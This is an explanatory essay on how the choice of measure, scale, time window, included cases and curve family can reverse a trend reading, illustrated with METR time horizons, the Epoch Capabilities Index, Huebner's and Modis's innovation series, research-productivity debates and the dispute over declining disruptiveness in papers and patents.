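# How the choice of data, time window and measure can reverse the reading of a technological trend, and what this means for forecasts of AI progress

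## What does it mean to say that a technology is speeding up?

A trend reading is a claim that a series of measurements is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. Historians make such claims about the pace of invention, engineers about computer chips, and forecasters now about artificial intelligence (AI). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the speed of AI progress underlies large bets on AI infrastructure and debates about AI policy, and that researchers disagree sharply about it. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, while others expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as earlier technologies did.

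Part of this disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet. But a good deal of it goes back to decisions that an analyst takes before fitting any curve. There are five:

- The quantity. Someone who asks whether invention is speeding up could count patents, patents per inhabitant, or only the inventions that historians consider important.
- The scale on which to read that quantity, such as raw units, logarithms, or an index whose zero point is a matter of convention.
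- The time window, meaning the span between the first and last dates in the analysis.
- The cases to include. For AI this could be every model, or only record-setting models, which scored higher than every earlier model when they came out.
- The family of curves to fit, for example a straight line, a line with a bend in it, or an S-curve.

Nobody can skip any of these. Dragging a default trend line across a spreadsheet column settles all five, whether or not the analyst notices.

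### One series, three readings

Suppose a technology scores 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in five successive years. Its level is its score in a given year, and its increment is the difference between one year's level and the next. The growth rate is the proportional change per year, which is the increment divided by the earlier year's level. The doubling time is how long the level would take to double at that growth rate. For a growth rate of $g$ per year, it is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

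| Year | Level | Increment | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 300% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 125% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 78% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 56% | 1.55 |

The increments rise every year while the growth rates fall, so the technology is speeding up by the first measure and slowing down by the second. Two people can keep contradicting each other about the trend until one of them says which measure they mean.

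The series looks steady if we take square roots, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The square root can be a real quantity. For example, if the numbers in the series are the areas of the largest square screen that a factory can make, their square roots are the lengths of the screen's sides, which grow by one unit a year. The most useful reading depends on whether we care about the side of the screen, its area or the percentage gain in area.

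Plotting a series on a logarithmic scale means choosing to judge its speed by its growth rate. Equal distances on the scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The series above curves upwards on an ordinary scale but flattens on a logarithmic one.

The general definition is short. Let $y(t)$ be the quantity at time $t$ and $f$ the scale on which the analyst reads it. The series is speeding up on that scale if $f(y)$ rises by larger and larger steps in equal times, which for a smooth curve means that the second derivative of $f(y(t))$ is positive. With $f(y) = y$ this is a claim about increments, and with $f(y) = \ln y$ it is a claim about growth rates. A line of calculus connects the two:

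$$(\ln y)'' = \frac{y''}{y} - \left(\frac{y'}{y}\right)^2$$

The term after the minus sign is never negative, so a growing series with a rising growth rate always has rising increments. However, rising increments don't guarantee a rising growth rate. For the toy series $y = t^2$, the increments keep growing, but the right-hand side is $2/t^2 - 4/t^2$, which is negative at every date.

### The growth curves

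Four curves cover most of what people claim about technologies.

| Curve | Formula | Increments | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | constant | falls |
| Exponential | $y = a\,e^{rt}$ | rise | constant at $r$ |
| Superexponential (here hyperbolic) | $y = a/(t_0 - t)$ | rise | rises, as $1/(t_0 - t)$ |
| Logistic | $y = K/(1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)})$ | rise until $y = K/2$, then fall | falls throughout, as $r(1 - y/K)$ |

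Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate $r$, so its doubling time, $\ln 2 / r$, is also constant, and its curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growth is superexponential if the proportional rate rises. One example is the hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, $t_0$.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling $K$. The curve steepens until its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and then begins to flatten. The growth rate, however, falls from the start. It has lost a tenth of its initial value when the curve reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and half at the inflection point. For the whole first half of its rise, a technology on an S-curve therefore behaves like the toy series, with its increments going up while its growth rate goes down.

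### Two measures of AI progress

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a system can do in the real world. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents usually finish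 tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the system doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

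The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, because any one benchmark is informative only for a short while. Epoch AI explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a benchmark, a good model and an excellent one both score 100%, and models pass through the range in between too fast to show a long-run trend. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview. A statistical procedure estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models rank higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the absolute values have no meaning. It makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable"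 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because moving the zero would change the percentage. On the ECI, speeding up means that the number of points gained per year has increased.

A two-hour horizon or a score of 150 describes one model, so calculating a rate of progress requires several models and their dates. METR and Epoch AI therefore plot each model against its release date. A single METR horizon is very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the slope across models is much easier to estimate precisely, because their horizons range over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them, so the exponential pattern in its chart is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method.

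The two charts tend to give opposite impressions when viewed side by side, because the ECI climbs in roughly a straight line while the time horizon, on a linear scale, curves upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that they are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. This is supported by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that, when the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 10 ECI points a year means the time horizon quadruples every year. Lewis also argues that neither axis measures capability itself, which would leave the question of whether *capability* is accelerating without an answer. One can reject this second claim and still accept that the charts show the same trend. In either case, it is possible to say how the time horizon or the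 ECI is changing, as long as the question specifies which one.

### The five choices in a single study

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is unusually explicit about all five choices. Epoch AI used four quantities: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. For the scale, it replaced the time horizon with its logarithm, so a straight line on that scale represents exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve represents double-exponential growth in hours.

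The time window varied by measure. The ECI data went back to March 2022, but WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI concedes that such a short period makes a change of pace hard to detect. It selected data points under four rules. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, and one of these drew a line between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI then fitted eight families of curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola.

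Using the same methods, the analysts found that progress was speeding up on three of the four measures but holding steady on the fourth, WeirdML. They suggest that WeirdML may differ because its record is short or because developers have not aimed their recent training at tasks of that sort, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Differences of size and differences of sign

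Some choices of data, time window or measure change how fast a technology seems to be advancing, and others change whether it seems to be speeding up at all. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Two forecasters who each adopt one of these figures as the growth rate disagree about how fast the growth is, but both believe it is rapid and exponential. A forecaster who compares the figures and concludes that the growth rate has risen is claiming that progress has sped up, and needs evidence that the difference is more than noise.

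Critics who dispute how fast AI is improving can sound as if they deny that it is improving at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at real work inside OpenAI and Google instead of benchmark tasks. He reports that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew from June to October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

In a dispute about Anthropic, whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on which models are included. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with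 an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, at the model Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the points quite well. If that is right, adding the unreleased models settled whether progress had sped up, but the estimate of how much still depends on the choice of curve.

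If a time horizon is 1 hour today and grows threefold a year, it will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 4.7 years. At tenfold growth a year, it will take 2.2 years. An error in the growth rate therefore changes the forecast date, but an error in the shape of the curve can matter much more. If the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours, the horizon will never reach 167 hours, and if growth is superexponential, it could get there well before either estimate.

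### Choosing before and after seeing the result

It also matters whether an analyst makes a choice before or after seeing the results. Epoch AI compared its curves by how well they predicted later data six months in advance, but it could have used any of five distances, from the next model only to a full year ahead. Four measures, four rules for the cases and eight curves make 128 combinations, and the five distances raise the number of possible scores to at least 640. An analyst who looked through all of them and published the most striking could support almost any reading without falsifying any numbers.

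Suppose progress is perfectly steady, and each of the 16 pairings of a measure with a case rule has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a speed-up by accident. If the pairings were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. The pairings share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Fixing a choice before seeing the data doesn't make it a good one, and some sensible choices can only be made afterward. For the three measures that sped up, Epoch AI's best-performing description gave reasoning models their own trend line. The first of those models had appeared in September 2024, well before the study, and by then their scores were common knowledge. In such cases, an analyst can show the alternatives. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held under all four rules for selecting cases. dprkay, who also chose after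 seeing the data, posted several versions of METR's chart, including one with only public models and one without trend lines.

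## How can the record of invention show both decline and acceleration?

The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873 and was declining rapidly. In the same year, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues that technological change is speeding up towards a "singularity", when change comes too fast for people to follow. Both relied on lists of important events, but Huebner divided the number of inventions by the number of people alive, while Kurzweil looked at how quickly one milestone followed another. Both results can be true if the population is growing, because inventions per person can fall even as milestones come closer together.

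### Inventions per person

Huebner started from a published chronology of science and technology and kept the 7,198 events that came after the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, people would have more and more to build on, so the rate per person should grow exponentially. If there was a limit, he expected the rate to follow a bell curve, peaking about halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero.

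Averaged by decade, the rate was highest around 1845. Since a growing population distorts a simple bell curve, he fitted a modified one:

$$r = 15.11\,P^{0.3078}\exp\left\{-0.00001732\,\left[P^{0.3078}(t-1832)\right]^2\right\}$$

Here $r$ is the number of events per year per billion people, $P$ is world population in billions and $t$ is the year. This curve peaks in 1873. To find out how close we are to the limit, Huebner multiplied $r$ by $P$, which gives events per year, and added these up over all time, past and future. By 2004 the world had reached 85% of the total, and he projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038. But the area under a bell curve is always finite, so his choice of curve guaranteed a limit, and the data only determined where it was.

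His second series divided the number of patents issued to US residents by the US population. This avoids one weakness of the first series, which is that much of the world's population growth happened in poor countries that contributed little to new technology. Patents per head peaked in 1916, and he took this as further evidence of a limit.

Huebner finds a decline because he divides the number of innovations by world population. He acknowledges that there were more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th, but world population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000. His formula gives about 26 innovations a year in 1900 and 36 in 2000, a rise of 42%, while the annual rate per billion people falls from 15.7 to 5.9. With standard population figures, the formula's yearly count peaks around 1980, more than a century after the per-person rate does.

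Someone who looked only at the cumulative total would have had trouble telling whether technology was approaching a limit. The exponential Huebner fitted to the total for 1453 to 1873 grows by 0.7% a year, doubling about once a century. He notes that the total kept growing exponentially after 1873, because population did, and fell noticeably below that curve only from the middle of the 20th century. Even in 2004, the exponential is at about 90 and his limited curve is at 85 on the same scale.

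### The choice of denominator

Huebner argues that dividing by population is a cautious choice, because dividing by anything that grew faster would make the decline steeper. One of his alternatives is world GDP per head, which grew 9.62-fold over the century. The table divides the yearly counts from his fitted curve by several such measures. The last row uses total GDP, whose growth is the product of his growth factors for population and GDP per head.

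| Yearly count divided by | Growth of the denominator, 1900–2000 | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | +42% |
| world population | 3.77-fold | −62% |
| world GDP per head | 9.62-fold | −85% |
| total world GDP | 36-fold | −96% |

He makes a similar case for education spending per head. He had no world figures for it, but US education spending rose from 3.3% to 7.7% of GDP between 1950 and 2002. Education would give as mild a decline as population does only if its share of world income had shrunk by a factor of 2.55. He also thinks the list overcounts recent innovations. For example, it has 37 entries for space shuttle missions, though arguably only the first mission demonstrated new technology.

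The argument about denominators is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't show that we should divide at all. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that everyone can use an idea at the same time. So when we measure how fast new technology reaches the world, an invention shouldn't count for less because more people can use it. Measuring how hard it is to invent things does require a denominator, but it should be the effort that goes into inventing. Population is a crude proxy for that effort, and GDP per head is a worse one.

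Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators are a declining percentage of the world population. If so, inventions per person can fall even if each innovator remains as productive as ever.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, criticised the patent series. According to Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, patents per head had fallen to half their peak by 1985 and recovered to 75% of it by 1999, when Huebner's data ended. Smart replied that the most recent data put them at 95%, still slightly below the peak. That comparison is two decades old, so it doesn't show whether the peak stands today. It does undermine the bell curve, because so large a recovery doesn't fit a curve that keeps falling after its peak. However, the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent laws changed a lot over the period, so some of the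 fall and some of the recovery may reflect changes in what counts as a patent.

Smart also objected that lists miss a lot of modern progress, because new technologies are now built into everyday products with little notice. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under their hoods is very different. The Adam Smith Institute defends the list by citing a 2012 comparison by Woodley, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. This makes it less likely that the decline comes from the peculiarities of one chronology. But both sources could still undercount recent inventions, and the correlation doesn't show what the number of inventions should be divided by.

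### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Lists of great milestones usually suggest acceleration. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, Korotayev (2018) traces one of Kurzweil's main charts to dates compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis. On the chart, the time between successive milestones shrinks from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential and expected the singularity around 2045. Modis had used the same dates to argue that the acceleration was already over.

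Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pooled 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones running from the big bang to the internet. He wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added, and defined its importance as the added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which gives

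$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $\Delta C_i$ is the complexity added by milestone $i$, $I$ is the common importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the time to the next milestone. "Complexity" on this definition is simply a constant divided by a gap between dates, so a chart of it shows how frequently milestones arrive.

Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number instead of its date as the horizontal axis. An exponential fitted with a confidence level of 30%, and the slope of a logistic curve, which rises and falls like a bell, fitted with 70%. He preferred the logistic, on which complexity grew fastest around 1990. But a 30% confidence level is no reason to reject the exponential, and Modis appealed to common sense as well as to the fits. His preference also agrees with his view in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that natural growth processes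 that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves.

Korotayev argues that both Kurzweil's word "exponential" and his expectation of a singularity are mistaken. Measured in calendar time, the frequency of milestones follows a hyperbola:

$$y_t = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of milestones per year and $t$ is the year. A hyperbola arises if each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction $q$ of the one before. Frequency then grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, but a gap of length $G$ and all the later gaps add up to only $G/(1-q)$ years. The milestones therefore converge on a finite date, and their frequency at any point is $1/(1-q)$ divided by the years remaining until then. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.51, so each gap is about half as long as the last.

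The hyperbola fits the dates with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Korotayev also tested a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and shared no sources with him. The best-fitting curve was almost identical, with its singularity in 2027. Korotayev thinks these dates more plausibly mark an inflection point than a time when progress becomes infinitely fast. After that point, he expects the pace of global evolution to slow down over the long term.

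A fit this good is less impressive than it looks, because recent events are easier to list. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats his 2012 warning that fewer events stand out in society's collective memory the further back we look, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. The dates Kurzweil used fit this explanation well, with two to four milestones in each tenfold span of age, from 1–10 billion years ago down to 100–1,000 years ago. Anyone who names about three events per tenfold span will produce a hyperbola that rises steeply near the present, whatever the true pace of change. Modis's grouping biases the result in the same direction, because he sorted the dates into time buckets that widen going backwards and chose their widths so that each held one cluster.

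Panov's agreement with Modis can't rule this out because, although their sources were different, both were looking back from about 2000. A list drawn up in 1900 would be a better test. If fading memory is the cause, the milestones on that list should crowd towards 1900 instead.

Modis replies that the most important events are not forgotten over time. He adds that his curve depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. This partly defends his own peak, but it does not defend an acceleration over billions of years. Even for the recent period, the argument is not fully convincing, because Huebner's data have a peak in the second half of the 17th century, when Newton developed calculus, but Modis has no separate milestone between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution.

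### How the milestone forecasts fared

The exponential and logistic readings of 2002 gave very different predictions. Under the exponential, the next three gaps between milestones were 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years. Counted from the internet milestone in 1995, these put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and all later ones would have arrived by around 2020. The logistic put the next milestone 38 years after 1995, in 2033. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, published about twenty years later, Modis reports that none of the three exponential milestones appeared. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

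Modis has since decided that the milestone came early. He now counts AI as having arrived in 2023, ten years ahead of the logistic forecast and about fifteen years after the exponential one. So the logistic did better, though both missed. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, restates the case with 14 milestones in human history. These are the latest six:

| Milestone | Year | Years until the next |
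|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27–29 (forecast) |

No gap in this table is longer than the one before it, so milestones are still arriving more frequently, although the gaps no longer halve each time. The decline Modis describes is in the extrapolated part of his curve, which puts the next milestone around 2050 and the one after around 2085 to 2092. Changing a single date would also change this reading. If we dated AI to 2010, the last gap would be 15 years, a third of the one before, and the acceleration would look as strong as ever.

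Someone has to decide which events count as milestones. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates for the 2025 analysis, but the main lists came from Sagan, Boyer, Modis himself with a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions he checked and edited. Four other scientists saw the resulting list, and each proposed one or two additions. Modis dated each milestone by when its impact began to be felt, which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

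Modis therefore made the forecast, keeps the list and judges whether the forecast came true. He recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he doubted that people would remember Facebook in a thousand years. The current list includes social media in the 2023 milestone. A judge who treated it as a separate milestone, dated to about 2008, would count it as a successful prediction of the exponential. For a fair test, other people would need to set the criteria before the forecast date.

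### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The number of researchers, or the money spent on research, is a better measure of inventive effort than population. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so they calculate productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so on this measure each researcher is less than an eighteenth as productive. The forum post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* cites their figure for the whole US economy, which now has 23 times as many researchers as in 1930, while growth has stayed at about 2% a year.

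Using a growth rate as the numerator strongly affects the result. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for 40 years, the number added per year rises about a million-fold. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors per year as before. An OECD essay on the debate finds considerable agreement that constant proportional improvement has tended to require more and more research. The dispute is over whether proportional improvement per researcher is the right measure of how hard ideas are to find.

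*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) divides new patents by research spending instead. It links patent records to US Census data on all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, research inputs tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same divergence that worried Bloom and colleagues. Yet patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose.

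A little algebra shows when these findings conflict. Let $A$ be the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ the new ideas per year and $H$ the number of researchers. The models in this debate have the form

$$\dot A = \delta H A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how much the existing stock gets in the way of further growth. Bloom and colleagues look at $(\dot A/A)/H$, which equals $\delta A^{-\beta}$ and falls whenever $\beta$ is positive. Fort and colleagues look at $\dot A/H$, which equals $\delta A^{1-\beta}$ and rises as long as $\beta$ is below 1. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, research productivity falls on one definition and rises on the other.

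We can estimate $\beta$ by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of output. For computer chips, the figures above give about 0.2, so both readings can be true. For the US economy they give nearly 2, so patents per researcher should be falling too. The two readings therefore conflict for the whole economy if patents are a good count of ideas and output grows in step with ideas. Fort and colleagues reject the second condition. They find a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker, but other factors predict lower growth in the later years, especially after 2002.

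Fort and colleagues' result also depends on which firms and patents they include. Among publicly listed companies, patents per research dollar fell, as earlier economists had found. But these companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%, so a study limited to them misses a growing part of US invention. When Fort and colleagues counted only breakthrough patents, or weighted patents by how often other firms cited them, the ratio rose even for listed companies.

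Average productivity could rise even as the last dollar spent achieved less and less, so Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents early in the period and 0.48% more by 2016. These estimates aren't causal, and the standards for granting patents may have changed, though the estimates do adjust for changes that affected all firms alike. Fort and colleagues also concede that patents cover only some ideas. If the ideas that matter most for growth aren't patented, they could be getting harder to find while patents get easier to produce. Firms may also now benefit less from one another's ideas, a possibility the researchers raise, which would slow growth even if each firm found new ideas as easily as before.

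## Can gaps and selection rules in a data set create a trend?

A count of patents doesn't measure whether new inventions break with earlier technology or refine it. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure this with citations, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They used about 45 million papers dating back to 1945 and 3.9 million patents dating back to 1980. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the reported fall in the average disruption score at around 90%. Since the 2023 paper, researchers have argued about whether older works score highly because they were disruptive or because the databases are missing their references.

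### How the index works

If a work is disruptive, people who build on it should no longer need the earlier work that it cites. If it consolidates existing knowledge, they will tend to cite both. The index turns this idea into a number between −1 (consolidating) and 1 (disruptive):

$$CD_t = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

All three counts cover works published within $t$ years (usually five) of the paper or patent. $N_F$ is the number of works that cite the paper or patent but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper or patent itself.

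Suppose three later papers cite a paper, and two of them also cite at least one of its references. If no other later paper cites any of those references, the index is $(1-2)/3$, or about −0.33, so the paper counts as mildly consolidating. Adding three papers that cite only the references would bring the index to $(1-2)/6$, or about −0.17.

Now suppose the database is missing the paper's reference list. No later paper can be counted as citing those references, so $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, all three citing papers count towards $N_F$, and the index is $3/3 = 1$. Any work with no recorded references and at least one citation also has an index of 1. If it has no citations either, the index is 0/0, which is undefined.

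A few works with no recorded references can dominate an average, because each scores 1. If every other work scores 0.02 throughout, and the share without recorded references falls from 30% to 3% as record-keeping improves, the average index drops from 0.31 to 0.05, although no work has become less disruptive.

### Papers with missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that flaws in the data drove the decline reported in the 2023 study. A bug in the plotting software had dropped all works with a score of exactly 1 from that study's histograms, although the averages still included them. These works comprised 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, between 4% and 5% of each sample. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

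Holst and colleagues checked whether these works really lacked references by drawing random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. They drew the papers from SciSciNet, an open database, because the original source, Web of Science, is closed.

Holst and colleagues also re-examined a Monte Carlo test in which Park and colleagues compared the real citation network with many randomised versions. The randomisation shuffled who cites whom but preserved each work's publication year and its numbers of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average index fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. A work with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle, so it keeps its score of 1.

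### Patents whose references are too old

Many patents in the 2023 study are missing references because the study left out all citations to patents published before 1976. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2026) gives the example of a patent issued in 1980 that cites 13 patents from between 1958 and 1974. In the 2023 data, it has no references. A patent from 2003 has all 11 of its references in the data, because the oldest dates from 1987.

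With the older citations missing, the average index falls from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. When Macher and colleagues put them back, it falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The missing citations account for 0.30 of the original decline of 0.34, or 88%. If the series had started in 1976, its first value would have been 0.99, and almost every patent would have looked like a breakthrough.

Macher and colleagues also moved the cutoff, first to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, the average index started high just after the new cutoff and then fell steeply towards the level found in the complete data. This is strong evidence that the cutoff creates the drop, because the timing of a real change in invention would not depend on where an analyst put the cutoff.

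The corrected decline can still sound small or large, because it is 2% of the distance from −1 to 1 but 44% of the 1980 value. By Macher and colleagues' count, the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially since 2008. Their count includes citations to patent applications, which the 2023 study left out and which became more common after a 1999 law required applications to be published.

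### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the problem was in the critics' data. The share of papers without recorded references was nearly three times as large in SciSciNet as in the Web of Science sample that Park and colleagues had used. Holst and colleagues had included editorials, news items and other documents that rarely cite anything, as well as the humanities, where almost 70% of entries had no recorded references. Of the 100 papers Holst's team had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. The 2023 study had excluded the other three.

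This weakens the 93% figure as evidence about the original study. But it doesn't show whether the 972,161 Web of Science papers with a score of 1 really lack references, because the sample came from a different database.

Park and colleagues also object to dropping all works without references. Some founding patents in biotechnology cite no earlier patents because there was little to build on, and a study of disruption should include them. A regression can include such works and adjust for them separately. Holst and colleagues had proposed a model of this kind. When Park and colleagues ran it on the original data, the index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

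The decline for papers is 0.082, or 4% of the index's full range. But most papers have scores so close together that a difference of this size would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. Park and colleagues compare the decline to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Both descriptions are correct, which partly explains why one side sees a large decline and the other sees almost none in the same data.

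For patents, the adjustment solves only part of the problem:

| Treatment of the patent data | Fall in the average index, 1980–2010 |
|---|---|
| Citations to patents from before 1976 left out | 0.34 |
| Same gap, with an adjustment for patents without recorded references and other controls | 0.155 |
| All citations to earlier granted patents included | 0.04 |

A 1982 patent with nine references from before 1976 and one from after would appear in the data with only one reference. The adjustment doesn't apply to it, even though its score can still be far too high. The rows use somewhat different patents and controls, so we can't subtract one from another exactly. Still, the complete citation record is better evidence than a regression on a record with a known gap.

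In new Monte Carlo checks for their reply, Park and colleagues compared the real citation network with shuffled ones. They argue that shuffling largely preserves $N_R$, so the average index should fall in both. They therefore removed $N_R$ from the formula and found a decline in the real network but a flat line in the shuffled one. This check can't rule out missing references as the cause of the entire decline. After a shuffle, hardly any paper cites both a work and its references, so nearly every work scores about 1 and the line is flat whether or not references are missing. A better check is their regression that adjusts for works without references and controls for each work's score in the shuffled networks. In that regression, the decline is still statistically significant for both papers and patents.

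### Where the dispute stands

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title says that data artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, whereas the 2024 version called them "the hidden drivers". But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, the VUB in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, his team replied that the decline still appears with the critics' own tools and that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are not research.

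Both sides accept that the 2023 histograms were wrong, and under the formula a cited work without recorded references always scores 1. They disagree about how many of the Web of Science papers have this problem and how much of the decline remains without them. According to The Economist, Holst says that his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there too, while Funk says the team did this improperly. Curry and Waltman point out that outsiders can't easily check, because Park's team was not allowed to share the data.

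Even complete records might not settle the question. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that the growth of the literature lowers the index by itself. As papers' reference lists get longer, later papers are more likely to cite something on those lists, which raises $N_R$ and $N_B$. After adjusting for this, they found no meaningful trend between 1995 and 2015. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the steepest decline came before 1995, and that leaving out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations may have removed disruptive work.

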